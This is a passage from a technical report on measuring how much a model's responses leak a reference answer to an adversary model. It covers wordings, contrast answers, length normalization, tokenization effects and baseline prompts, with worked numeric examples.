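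Averaging the log-probabilities also gives the wrong sign. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for questions with several valid answers, after adjusting each log-probability for length. The paper trains a model to search for information and rewards each search by how much the retrieved documents raise the log-probability of the right answer compared with random documents. The average penalizes a model for settling on one wording, because the log-probabilities of the other wordings can fall without limit while that of the favored wording cannot rise above zero. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm avoids the problem. The averages here are 0.25 and 0.475, and their log ratio is 0.64, the same as for the totals.

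Using only the most likely wording gives the right sign but overstates the gain, because "NSW" had only 60% of the fact's probability before and about 95% after. With K wordings, the total probability is between one and K times that of the most likely wording, so the log ratio for that wording differs from the log ratio for the total by at most ln K, or 0.69 nats for two wordings. This may be acceptable for short answers with few wordings, but the limit grows as wordings are added.

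The total probability across wordings is the right quantity if the list is complete and the wordings don't overlap. If the score leaves out the probability that the text stops after the answer, adding "New South Wales" and "New South Wales, Australia" counts the longer one twice. The wordings must also be equally specific. "Australia" is not a paraphrase of "New South Wales", and it may be probable enough to make up most of the total.

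A complete list is rarely available, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, but their reasoning can be adapted to put bounds on the fact's probability. It is at least the total probability of the listed correct wordings and at most one minus the total for the known wrong answers. If the wrong answers in the example have a total probability of 0.40 before and 0.03 after, the fact's probability is between 0.50 and 0.60 before and between 0.95 and 0.97 after, so its log ratio is between 0.46 and 0.66 nats. This is precise enough for a one-line answer. A technical answer of several sentences has so many possible wordings that any list will contain only a tiny part of the probability, and the bounds will be too wide to use.

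### Grading meaning and ranking answers

Long answers may need a method that doesn't depend on a list. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) compares three ways of estimating how likely a model is to give useful information. The first is to compute the probability of one specific text, which takes a single pass but may not match the real likelihood of a useful answer. The second is to compute the probability of an informative keyword within that text, given the words before it. This also takes one pass and yields higher probabilities, but it assumes that someone can supply the preceding words. The third is to sample answers and check whether the keyword appears anywhere in them. This comes closest to the likelihood of a useful answer but takes much more computation.

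Keywords have their own weaknesses. "Wales" would be a poor keyword for the apple example, since it is easy to predict after "New South". A check for "New South Wales" anywhere in an answer would also accept "It did not come from New South Wales".

Grouping sampled answers by meaning deals with both problems. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a model answers many paraphrases of a question and evaluators cluster the answers that mean the same thing. The share of samples in the correct cluster estimates the probability of the fact in any wording, including those nobody listed. The paper's experiments used fixed options, which need no clustering, and the results for one model on one dataset stabilized at about 100 samples over 20 paraphrases. That many samples is enough for facts of moderate probability, but the procedure, like other sampling methods,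 will miss very improbable answers and can produce hazardous text.

Evaluators can also test whether the adversary model ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact this way. The definition covers all paraphrases of the question and of the correct answer, and all plausible wrong answers in all their wordings. For one wording of the question, knowledge is the fraction of pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the correct one scores higher. The overall degree of knowledge is the average of this fraction over all wordings of the question, where 1 is perfect knowledge. The score can be the answer's likelihood, its likelihood adjusted for length, or the probability that the model calls the answer true when asked.

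In the example, suppose the wrong answers "New Zealand" and "Tasmania" have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.10 before the responses, and 0.02 and 0.01 after them. Pairing each of the two correct wordings with each wrong answer gives four pairs. Before the responses, the correct wording is more probable in three of them, since "New South Wales" at 0.20 is less probable than "New Zealand". Afterwards, it is more probable in all four. The ranking score rises from 0.75 to 1 although the reference wording has become less probable.

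Ranking doesn't measure the size of the lead, so it is a poor way to detect small disclosures. Wordings also still compete with each other if the underlying score is plain likelihood. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher once "U.S. of A." replaced "USA". Under the full definition, a model could have learned a fact perfectly well and still score below 1 because of one unusual wording.

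### The wording of the question

Gekhman and colleagues' definition covers all paraphrases of a question, but their experiment used only one wording of each question. They tested about 1,700 questions on three models and sampled 1,000 answers per question, so more wordings would have multiplied an already large amount of computation. Leakage evaluators are likely to make the same compromise, and recent measurements show what they could miss.

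*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. But for up to 23% of the questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict over all wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting verdicts.

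Random variation in sampling doesn't explain this. In a second study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had four models answer seven wordings of each question, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the disagreement rate was 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% within the same wording. In the one exception, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so its correctness had little room to vary.

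In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when they scored options by log-likelihood, but only 0.005 when another model judged its written answers. Leakage measures based on likelihood may also exaggerate differences between prompts. A template that makes the model more likely to answer "(2)" will lower the probability of "B", regardless of the model's knowledge.

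The two sets of results are compatible because Hua and colleagues mainly report average accuracy, which also changed little in the first study by Faghih and colleagues. Correctness on individual questions still varied when human annotators carefully graded the answers for Hua and colleagues. It was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Researchers who evaluate leakage question by question therefore can't rely on these changes averaging out.

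Keeping the question's wording fixed before and after removes only part of the problem. Suppose one wording has a before score of 0.05 and another has 0.20, but the responses state the answer so clearly that both reach 0.90. The log ratios are 2.89 and 1.50 nats, and the IIL values are 2.60 and 1.35, so the first wording makes the leak look almost twice as large even though the responses are identical.

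The appropriate figure depends on the adversary. Someone who can rephrase the question and recognize a good answer already had access to the 0.20, so the lower figure better represents what the responses added for that person. For someone limited to one wording, evaluators should average the probabilities over several wordings of the question, both before and after the responses. Adding them, as evaluators would for wordings of the answer, could give a total above one because each wording of the question has its own distribution over answers. In the example, the averages are 0.125 before and 0.90 after, a log ratio of 1.97 nats.

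Reporting the range of leakage scores across rewordings would also help. BenchDrift, the method in *The Wording Effect* (2026), gives the worst, original and best accuracy over validated rewordings, and a leakage report could give the same three figures for its scores. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) notes that the POSIX index measures sensitivity by the change in likelihood between prompts with the same intent, which makes it closer to the leakage score than BenchDrift is.

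### Answers that are almost right

Scoring only one wording can miss a leak, but it can also indicate a leak when the adversary has learned nothing decisive. Most of a long answer may be words that any text on the subject would contain, while a single number or "not" determines whether the answer is right. Responses that make the other words more probable will raise the score of the true answer, but also that of a false answer that differs only in that number or "not".

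Suppose the reference answer is "The first tree grew from a chance seedling in 1868", and a contrast answer is the same sentence with 1886. The table compares responses that explain only that the tree was a chance seedling with responses that also give the year. The probabilities are invented, and the year counts as one token.

| | Before | After: seedling only | After: seedling and year |
|---|---|---|---|
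| Words before the year | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "1868" after those words | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| "1886" after those words | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Log ratio of the true answer | | 4.61 | 7.38 |
| Log ratio of the contrast answer | | 4.61 | 3.00 |
| Difference | | 0 | 4.38 |

With the first set of responses, the true answer gains 4.61 nats, or a factor of 100, but the false contrast answer gains exactly as much. So if the year was the secret, nothing leaked. With the second set, the false answer still gains 3 nats even though the responses give the correct year. A positive log ratio for a long answer is therefore weak evidence that its decisive part leaked.

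The difference between the log ratios isolates that part. It is the change in the log-odds between the true and the false answer. The words before the year cancel because both answers contain them. Words after the decisive item may not cancel, because the model predicts them from different preceding text. Putting the decisive item last, as here, avoids this problem.

IIL is about 0.02 nats for the first set of responses, but it can be just as low for a long answer that did leak, so it can't replace the contrast answer.

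Negation needs the same check. "The seedling was planted on purpose" and "The seedling was not planted on purpose" share nearly all their words, and responses about planting could make both more probable. Nobody appears to have measured how often such near misses score as high as true answers in leakage tests.

The choice of contrast answers affects how hard the test is. Gekhman and colleagues warn that randomly drawn wrong answers tend to be so obviously wrong that any scoring method ranks them below the truth. They sampled wrong answers from the model itself, and added the correct answer by hand when sampling missed it. Leakage evaluators could combine the model's own mistakes with versions of the reference answer that change each decisive number, unit, order of steps or negation. One contrast is seldom enough, since responses might rule out 1886 but leave 1867 as likely as the correct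 date, 1868.

Contrast answers should also match the reference answer's wording as closely as possible. If evaluators score several wordings of the correct answer, each needs its own false counterpart, so that a change in vocabulary affects both the true and false versions. A subject expert has to confirm that every contrast is false, because a number close to the correct one may work just as well. On a hazardous subject, the contrasts need the same restricted access as the reference answer, because a contrast that is wrong in only one place still reveals nearly all of the correct answer.

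## Answer length and the division of text into tokens

Even after evaluators choose one wording for the reference answer, the answer's likelihood depends on its length and on how the adversary model's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) splits it. These factors don't reflect what an adversary knows, but either one can change a leakage score by as much as a real disclosure does.

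### Why long answers have tiny probabilities

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer, even if the probability of each token stays the same. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.7, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.49, a ten-token answer 0.028, and a forty-token answer about 6 in 10 million.

This does not affect the log ratio, which only compares two scores. Suppose the responses raise the probability of each of forty tokens from 0.3 to 0.7. The log ratio is 40 × ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 33.9 nats. But IIL multiplies the log ratio by the after score, which gives about 0.00002 nats. The table shows the results for the same answer as the adversary model gives each token a higher probability.

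| Probability per token, after | Whole answer, after | Log ratio | IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0000006 | 33.9 | 0.00002 |
| 0.80 | 0.0001 | 39.2 | 0.005 |
| 0.90 | 0.015 | 43.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 46.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 47.8 | 31.9 |

Between the third row and the last, the log ratio grows by less than 4 nats while IIL becomes almost fifty times as large. Glukhov and colleagues avoided this problem because they scored option letters, where the answer is a single token and its after score can easily approach one. On a long written-out answer, IIL comes close to testing whether the adversary model can recite the reference text. An adversary that understood everything but worded it differently would score almost zero. A mean over questions whose answers differ in length would also depend mostly on the few long answers that the model could recite.

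### Dividing by length

The usual remedy is length normalization, which divides the log-likelihood by the length of the answer. Evaluators can count length in three ways:

- per token: log P(answer | prompt) / number of tokens
- per character: log P(answer | prompt) / number of characters
- per byte: log P(answer | prompt) / number of bytes

Computers store text in bytes. In the common UTF-8 encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and "é" takes two. In the worked example, "New South Wales" has three tokens and 15 characters, which take 15 bytes. Its gain of 1.335 nats is therefore 0.445 nats per token, or 0.089 nats per character or byte.

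Per-token normalization is common. *Shades of Zero* (2025), which measures how unexpected various events are to language models, averages log-probability over tokens because phrases split into more tokens tend to have lower probabilities. Liang and colleagues report their search rewards in nats per answer token and describe them as comparable across answers of different lengths.

Gekhman and colleagues take the exponential of the average log-probability, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For forty tokens, each with probability 0.7, the geometric mean is 0.7. IIL computed from geometric means is 0.7 × 0.847, or 0.59 nats per token, so the number of tokens no longer drives the score to zero and hides the leak.

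The geometric mean is not the probability of an answer. Gekhman and colleagues give the example of the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" Gemma 2 9B's ordinary probabilities for six candidate answers sum to about 0.77, but the normalized scores sum to about 1.18. The probabilities of different complete answers cannot sum to more than 1.

Normalization also changed which answer ranked higher. "Volvo", which counts as correct, had a probability of 0.012, against 0.001 for the wrong answer "BMW Group". After normalization, "BMW Group" led by 0.114 to 0.110. These figures fit a count of two tokens for "Volvo" and three for "BMW Group", since a cube root raises a number between 0 and 1 more than a square root does.

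Evaluators therefore can't use a normalized score to determine how often the adversary model would produce the answer, and the change in the score's log-odds no longer measures the strength of evidence. The bound that Glukhov and colleagues prove on accumulated IIL also requires real probabilities, so it does not apply to normalized scores.

### Dilution by uninformative tokens

Dividing by length creates a new problem because it dilutes the gain when only a few tokens contain the secret. Suppose an answer has two such tokens and the responses raise the probability of each from 0.05 to 0.5, a gain of 2.30 nats per token and 4.61 in total. If the answer also has eighteen tokens whose probabilities don't change, the average gain falls to 0.23 nats per token, even though the adversary has learned the same thing.

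Dividing by the number of characters or bytes dilutes the gain in the same way, because uninformative words add to that number too. Anyone who wanted to report low leakage could write wordy reference answers.

Dilution can also push a real gain below a threshold. Liang and colleagues set any gain or loss below 0.5 nats per token to zero, so that small fluctuations don't affect training. This threshold would keep the two-token gain of 2.30 and discard the twenty-token gain of 0.23. It does little harm in their work, where the answers are typically a few tokens long, but evaluators who applied it to longer technical answers could miss real leaks.

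Some dilution is unavoidable in ordinary prose because information is spread unevenly through it. Tsipidi and colleagues found that surprisal rises and falls through texts in six languages, partly following the structure of the discourse. An average over a whole answer may therefore describe few of its tokens well. In an extreme case, a model assigns a probability of 1 to nineteen tokens and one in a million to the twentieth, which is the number that matters. The geometric mean is 0.50, so an adversary with no idea of the number would appear to know half the answer.

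The total log ratio avoids dilution but accumulates small gains unrelated to the secret. If the responses share the style of the reference answer, each token might gain 0.05 nats. Over 200 tokens this adds up to 10 nats, more than twice the gain from the two informative tokens above. Subtracting the log ratio of a contrast answer should remove most of this gain.

The result also depends on the method of averaging over questions. If one question has the two-token answer and another has the twenty-token answer, the mean of the two per-token gains is 1.27 nats, while dividing the combined gain by the combined number of tokens gives 0.42 nats. Both could appear in a report as "average gain per token".

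### Scoring only the decisive tokens

A more direct remedy is to leave the uninformative tokens out of the score. Evaluators mark the tokens that determine whether the answer is right, run the adversary model on the whole answer as usual, and multiply only the probabilities of the marked tokens. The table applies this to the two answers above, assuming each of the eighteen other tokens has a probability of 0.8 both times.

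| Score in nats | Two-token answer | Twenty-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Log ratio per token | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| IIL from the full probability | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| IIL from geometric means | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| IIL from the decisive tokens | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Only the log ratio and the last row give the two answers the same score. All three versions of IIL agree for the short answer only by coincidence. The decisive-token score is the conditional probability of the decisive tokens for an adversary who already has the words before them. Jones and colleagues make the same assumption when they score a keyword.

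To find the tokens to score, evaluators can follow *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), which scores single metaphorical words within sentences. It records where the target word begins and ends in the text, then takes the smallest run of tokens that covers those characters. In another version, for cases where the words after the target matter, the prompt shows the sentence with a blank in place of the target and then the complete sentence, and the target is scored in the complete sentence.

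This version would help when the decisive item is in the middle of a reference answer, but it gives the adversary model the rest of the answer. If the rest makes that item easy to guess, the before score will be high and the measured leak small. This version measures whether the adversary could fill a gap, which is easier than a real adversary's task.

The choice of tokens determines what counts as the secret. In "The first tree grew from a chance seedling in 1868", the secret is the year if the question is when the apple originated, and "chance seedling" if the question is how. A subject expert should therefore mark the tokens before anyone has seen the responses. Choosing the tokens whose log-probability rose most would guarantee a positive result. If irrelevant text randomly raised or lowered every token's log-probability by 0.3 nats, the selected tokens would all show a gain of 0.3 nats.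 Choosing the tokens with the highest initial surprisal avoids this bias but tends to select unusual phrasing as well as facts.

Experts will sometimes disagree, so it would be sensible to have two of them mark the answer independently and report both scores. If a decisive item appears twice, only its first appearance should count, because teacher forcing gives it to the model before the second. Some answers have no decisive tokens. For example, when the secret is the order of several steps, the right and wrong answers may contain the same words. In that case, a contrast answer with the steps rearranged is a better test.

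### One string, many segmentations

A tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows several divisions, or segmentations, of the same string, although each answer so far has had a fixed list of tokens. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give a small example. If the vocabulary contains a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, the string "cab" can be divided as cab, c + ab, ca + b or c + a + b. The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the string's length. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count 52 for the word "Tokens" in the vocabulary of Llama 2 and more than 10^267 for the abstract of their paper.

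The tokenizer always chooses the same segmentation for a given string. In byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, it starts from single characters and joins neighboring pieces according to a fixed list of priorities until no rule applies. Evaluators who score this standard segmentation obtain one term of a sum:

P(string | prompt) = sum of P(segmentation | prompt) over all segmentations of the string

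No term in the sum is negative, so the standard score is a lower bound on the probability of the string. Geh and colleagues prove that computing the sum exactly is intractable in general, so researchers estimate it by importance sampling. They draw segmentations from a distribution that is easy to sample from, divide each one's probability under the language model by its probability of being drawn, and average the results.

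The estimates show that the probability missed by counting only one segmentation is usually small. In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) trained models on English and German news and compared scores with and without other segmentations. They used per-word perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per word. Counting other segmentations lowered perplexity by at most 1.9% in English, on scientific abstracts, and 0.9% in German, on general web text. The difference was negligible on news. The 1.9% reduction is equivalent to about 0.019 nats per word, or roughly one nat for a fifty-word answer.

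Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. The log-likelihood usually improved by less than 0.5%, but by 2.0% for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. Even these small percentages can matter over a whole answer. GPT-2's gap on Wikipedia was 0.005 bits per character, which would understate the log-likelihood of a 200-character answer by about 0.7 nats, roughly half the 1.335-nat gain in the apple example. At the rate for transcribed speeches, the understatement would be 2.8 nats, about twice that gain.

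The average also hides large errors for a few words. For about 90% of the word-like units in Wikipedia text, the sampling procedure used by Chirkova and colleagues gave the standard segmentation a probability above 0.999. The probability was below 0.5 for 0.7% of the units, including "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine". Geh and colleagues found a more extreme case, "Hypnopaturist". The standard segmentation, Hyp + nop + atu + rist, accounted for 0.0004 of the string's probability, while Hyp + no + patu + rist accounted for 0.9948. Scoring only the standard segmentation would understate the string's log-probability by 7.8 nats. Such errors matter here because a hazardous reference answer is likely to contain rare technical names.

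Geh and colleagues also found that estimates using several segmentations often improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions, by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average depending on the model. But the improvement came from estimates based on a small, tuned number of samples, and with more samples the estimates approached the standard score. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the standard score seriously misstates the probability of most answers.

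### Copying depends on the segmentation

An error of 7.8 nats would cancel if the standard segmentation had the same share of the string's probability in both terms of the log ratio. The same condition applies to different wordings of a fact. But the segmentation's share may well change when the responses contain the answer.

Cao and Rimell compared the surprisal of repeated words segmented as before with that of repeated words segmented differently. In scientific abstracts, words split into several tokens had an average surprisal of 17.6 at their first appearance. When such words reappeared, the average was 5.4 with the same segmentation and 18.0 with a different one, so seeing the word earlier did not help when the segmentation changed. Their models had learned from only one segmentation of each word, and a current model may recognize other segmentations more readily. Still, the result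 suggests that copying works largely at the level of tokens.

The division of text into tokens could inflate a leakage score. The adversary model's tokenizer also divides the responses, so "Hypnopaturist" would appear there in its standard segmentation. If the model copied those tokens, that segmentation's share of the string's probability would rise from 0.0004 to nearly one. This would add up to 7.8 nats to the log ratio, on top of any real increase in the string's probability. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in leakage tests. Evaluators can check for it by estimating the total probability across all segmentations of the few rare names in their reference answers, and Chirkova and colleagues have released code for doing so.

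Tokenization can also make the measure understate leakage. Most tokenizers attach a space to the beginning of the next word, so "Eastwood" in the middle of a sentence and "Eastwood" after an opening bracket can be different tokens. Capital letters and hyphens can have the same effect. If a name has one form in the responses and another in the reference answer, reading the responses may raise the reference answer's likelihood less than it would if the forms matched. Names and numbers in the reference answer should therefore appear as they would in running text.

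### Where words and answers begin and end

Attaching spaces to the beginnings of words causes a further problem because a word's own tokens then do not mark where it ends. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) illustrates this with "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the usual calculation cannot give "matron" a higher probability than "mat", although "matron" makes far more sense in that sentence. The probabilities of all possible next words can also sum to more than one.

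Pimentel and Meister (2024) independently derived the same correction in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*. They multiply the probability of the word's tokens by the probability that the next token starts a new word or ends the text, then divide the result by the same probability calculated just before the word. The correction needs no additional pass through the model.

In both papers, the correction modestly changed how well surprisal predicts people's reading times. Oh and Schuler found a poorer fit, while Pimentel and Meister found a slightly better one. The improvement was significant for only a few individual models but consistent across all of them together. Oh and Schuler suspect that the two groups' different statistical models explain the disagreement.

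When measuring leakage, the correction can matter more if evaluators score only the decisive tokens. Suppose the decisive word is "seed", the responses are about seedlings, and the tokenizer splits "seedling" into " seed" and "ling". The probabilities below are invented and assume that a new word is certain to begin at this point in both cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Token " seed" | 0.10 | 0.60 |
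| Word ends there | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Word "seed" | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The log ratio is 1.79 nats for the token "seed" but −0.41 nats for the word. The adversary model has become less likely to answer "seed", yet an uncorrected score would indicate a leak. The same problem has worse consequences for numbers, since a score for "4" may include the probability of "40" and "4.5".

Scoring a whole answer avoids most of this problem. If the answer is "seed and soil", the product of the token probabilities will include the low probability of " and" after " seed". Oh and Schuler point out that the probability of an entire sequence changes only by a factor for its final space, so only the end of the answer needs attention.

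*Shades of Zero* marks the end of each answer with a period. This excludes "seedling", but further sentences can still follow the period. An end-of-text token is stricter because it requires the model to stop, but it can also have a large effect on the log ratio for short answers. If the queried model's responses are terse, the adversary model might stop after "New South Wales" with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.2. This adds 1.386 nats to the log ratio, slightly more than the 1.335 from the words. An adversary learns nothing from this change, so evaluators should report the end token's contribution separately.

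The answer's measured probability also depends on how the text is split where the prompt meets the answer. If the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the reference answer starts with a space, the first token is " New", as it usually is in running text. If the prompt ends with a space and the answer starts without one, the first token is "New", which rarely follows a separate space in training text. The probability can then be low even when the model can produce the answer. A tokenizer may also join the last characters of the prompt to the first characters of the answer, so no set of tokens matches the answer exactly.

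Both errors can be invisible in the text. To avoid them, evaluators should tokenize the prompt and answer together, check that the answer begins at a token boundary, and use the same layout in both measurements.

### Comparing adversary models

When the same adversary model scores the same string twice, much of the effect of length and tokenization cancels in the log ratio, because the number of tokens and any fixed penalty for an awkward boundary or unusual segmentation are the same both times. The ratio still reflects changes that the responses cause, such as copying one segmentation, stopping sooner, or making a longer word more likely. A constant penalty also still lowers IIL, as it does with rare wordings.

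Per-token normalization is misleading when two adversary models use different tokenizers that divide the same answer into different numbers of tokens. Suppose the answer is "Metoposaurus", the name of an extinct amphibian. One model encodes it as a single token, while another splits it into five and gives each of the last four a probability of 0.99.

| | One token | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full probability, before → after | 0.010 → 0.500 | 0.0096 → 0.480 |
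| Geometric mean, before → after | 0.01 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.86 |
| Log ratio | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Log ratio per token | 3.91 | 0.78 |
| Log ratio per character | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IIL from the full probability | 1.96 | 1.88 |
| IIL from geometric means | 1.96 | 0.68 |

The two models are almost equally likely to give the name, both before and after. Yet the geometric mean gives the second model a high initial score, which makes its leak look much smaller. The later pieces of a rare name are usually easy to predict from the first, so they dilute the score in the same way as uninformative words. Tokenizers also split numbers differently, with some giving each digit its own token and others grouping up to three digits.

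The total log ratio is enough to compare models on the same reference answer. Dividing it by the answer's number of characters or bytes scales every model's result equally, so the comparison does not change. The division matters only when comparing answers of different lengths, where it brings back dilution. Cao and Rimell similarly divided by the number of words rather than tokens, because their segmentations had different numbers of tokens.

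Even the total log ratio is only approximately comparable between models with different tokenizers. A name can be divided into tokens in several ways, and the standard division may hold nearly all of the name's probability under one tokenizer but very little under another. The responses can also change that share in one model and not in the other. Scoring bytes directly would remove this difference, because a string can be divided into bytes in only one way. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) presents a method for computing byte probabilities from token-based models, and *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) addresses the same conversion for characters.

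No leakage study appears to have used either method, and the sizes reported above come from models released by early 2024. Until someone repeats the measurements on current models, a gap of a nat or two between adversary models on an answer full of rare names could be due to their tokenizers alone.

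## The baseline: separating information from the effect of added text

The before score comes from a prompt containing only the question. Adding the responses changes the prompt's format and lengthens it by perhaps several hundred words, which stay on one topic and repeat certain words. Any of these differences can change the likelihood of the reference answer, even if the responses contain nothing true or useful about the question. Evaluators therefore need a baseline prompt that has the same features without the information.

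### Copying and topic effects

A word becomes more probable simply because it is in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models simple factual questions, such as which continent Greece is on, and put a short text before each. The text was a fact of the same kind ("Japan is in Asia"), a fact about something else, or a single random word such as "Promotion". In every case, the word from the added text became more probable as the answer. Without the added text, such words typically had a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and adding it could multiply that probability by 10 to 100.

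As a log ratio, that is a gain of 2.3 to 4.6 nats, well above the 1.335 nats in the apple example. Responses that use a word from the reference answer in any context can therefore raise the score as much as a real disclosure would.

Irrelevant or random text also made the right answer slightly less likely in four of the five models, but related text could make it more likely. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's main language came first, "Spanish" was among its top answers. That sentence contains no information about Argentina, but it shows that the answer should be the name of a language. An adversary who wrote the question already knows what kind of answer to expect, so a leakage score should not count the gain.

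*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) reports the same effect for whole sentences. Putting a sentence in the prompt raised its log-probability by an average of 2.02 per token in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each tested with and without instruction tuning. For a ten-token sentence, that is about 20 nats if the logarithms are natural. The sentence was never the right answer to the question, and the effect also occurred with false statements.

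Larger models copied less but responded more to the topic. In the Qwen3 family, the gain for a copied sentence fell from 3.91 per token at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. Liu and Chu also scored sentences that neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question. On survey questions about values, the gain for these sentences rose from roughly 0.4–0.6 per token in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest. Using a stronger adversary model therefore doesn't remove these effects, and it makes controlling for topic more important.

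Copying is still common in recent models. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of seven models' written reasoning repeated short sequences from the prompt. At 8k, the shortest prompt length tested, 20.0% to 43.7% of three-item sequences were copies, and the share rose in every model as prompts got longer. Some copying is legitimate, since reasoning about a problem involves restating parts of it. The figures also describe generated text, not the probability of a fixed answer, but they suggest that copying could have a larger effect as more responses accumulate in the prompt.

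Researchers have tried to subtract the influence of the prompt since at least 2021. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four solved examples before each factual question. The model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. It also favored answers near the end of the prompt, overusing the last one by 16.1 percentage points and the first by 8.5.

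"Calibrate Before Use" measured how much a prompt biases a model toward particular answers by replacing the test input with "N/A". In a task that asks whether a text is positive or negative, an unbiased model should assign each answer a probability of 50% for "N/A", but with one prompt GPT-3 assigned "positive" 61.8%. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability for "N/A" raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

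Later work found that "N/A" is not neutral either. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that it favored certain answers and that repeating it made the bias worse. Random English words avoided this problem, but only words from the task's own subject area removed the bias associated with that subject. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a model deciding whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model tends to say yes. Leakage evaluators should therefore use several control texts from the same field as the responses instead of a placeholder.

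### Real documents against random ones

The IG-Search study by Liang and colleagues tested several baselines for answer likelihood. Their model had 3 billion parameters and searched Wikipedia. Each search returned three documents, which the model then summarized. The reward for each search was based on this gain:

gain = log P(answer | real documents) − average of log P(answer | random documents)

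The random documents and their summaries came from searches on other questions, and each calculation used three such sets. Everything from earlier searches stayed in the prompt. The random text was roughly the same length and format as the real text, so length and format should affect both terms about equally. An empty context would differ from the real one in length and structure as well as in information.

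One question was "Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?" The answer is Maximilian Wundt, father of Wilhelm. The answer's log-probability per token was −3.54 with random documents and −1.82 with the real ones, which named both men. The gain was 1.72 nats per token, so each token became about 5.6 times as probable on average.

The researchers compared baselines by training the model with each one and testing it on seven sets of questions. They measured exact match, the share of answers identical to an accepted answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles.

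| Text used in place of the real documents | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Random documents and their summary | 0.430 |
| Random documents, with the real summary kept | 0.428 |
| Lowest-ranked documents from the same search | 0.414 |
| Nothing | 0.403 |
| No likelihood reward in training | 0.403 |

With an empty context as the baseline, using the reward was no better than omitting it. The full method's average had a standard deviation of 0.005 over three training runs, so the gap between the first two rows could easily be chance, but the gap of 0.027 between the first and fourth is unlikely to be. However, all experiments used the same reward settings, which may have suited random documents better than the alternatives.

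These results show which baseline is useful in training, but they are only indirect evidence of which one gives a valid measurement. A training signal has to separate good searches from bad ones, but a measurement also has to be the right size. For example, the baseline in the second row of the table keeps the real summary, which often states the answer, so the control context still contains the information. Training with this baseline worked almost as well, but a leakage measurement that used it would subtract much of the leak.

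The third row raises a similar problem. Liang and colleagues attribute its lower result to low-ranked documents still being partly on topic, which reduces their contrast with the real ones. Evaluators measuring leakage want to remove the effect of topic, so the control that was less useful for training may be better for measurement.

The gains at each search are more direct evidence that the score is valid. Even before training, the first search produced the largest average gain. After training, the first two searches added 1.18 and 0.24 nats per token on single-step questions, and the first three added 0.91, 0.68 and 0.31 on multi-step questions. This pattern is expected if the score rises with the information retrieved, since a second search on a single-step question mostly repeats the first. But the first relevant document also introduces the topic and the answer's vocabulary, and random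 documents do not control for either.

Averaging log-probabilities across control contexts can mislead, as it can across several wordings of an answer. One control text that happens to suppress the answer can make a leak look much larger. Suppose the after score is 0.20 and two control contexts give 0.20 and 0.002. Averaging the logarithms gives a baseline of 0.02 and a gain of 2.30 nats, while averaging the probabilities first gives a baseline of 0.101 and a gain of 0.68 nats.

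### Why true information can lower the score

In another case from IG-Search, the question was when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The retrieved documents correctly stated that construction lasted from 1887 to 1889 and that the tower was the centerpiece of the 1889 World's Fair. The log-probability of "1889" was 0.24 nats per token lower with these documents (−0.42) than with random ones (−0.18).

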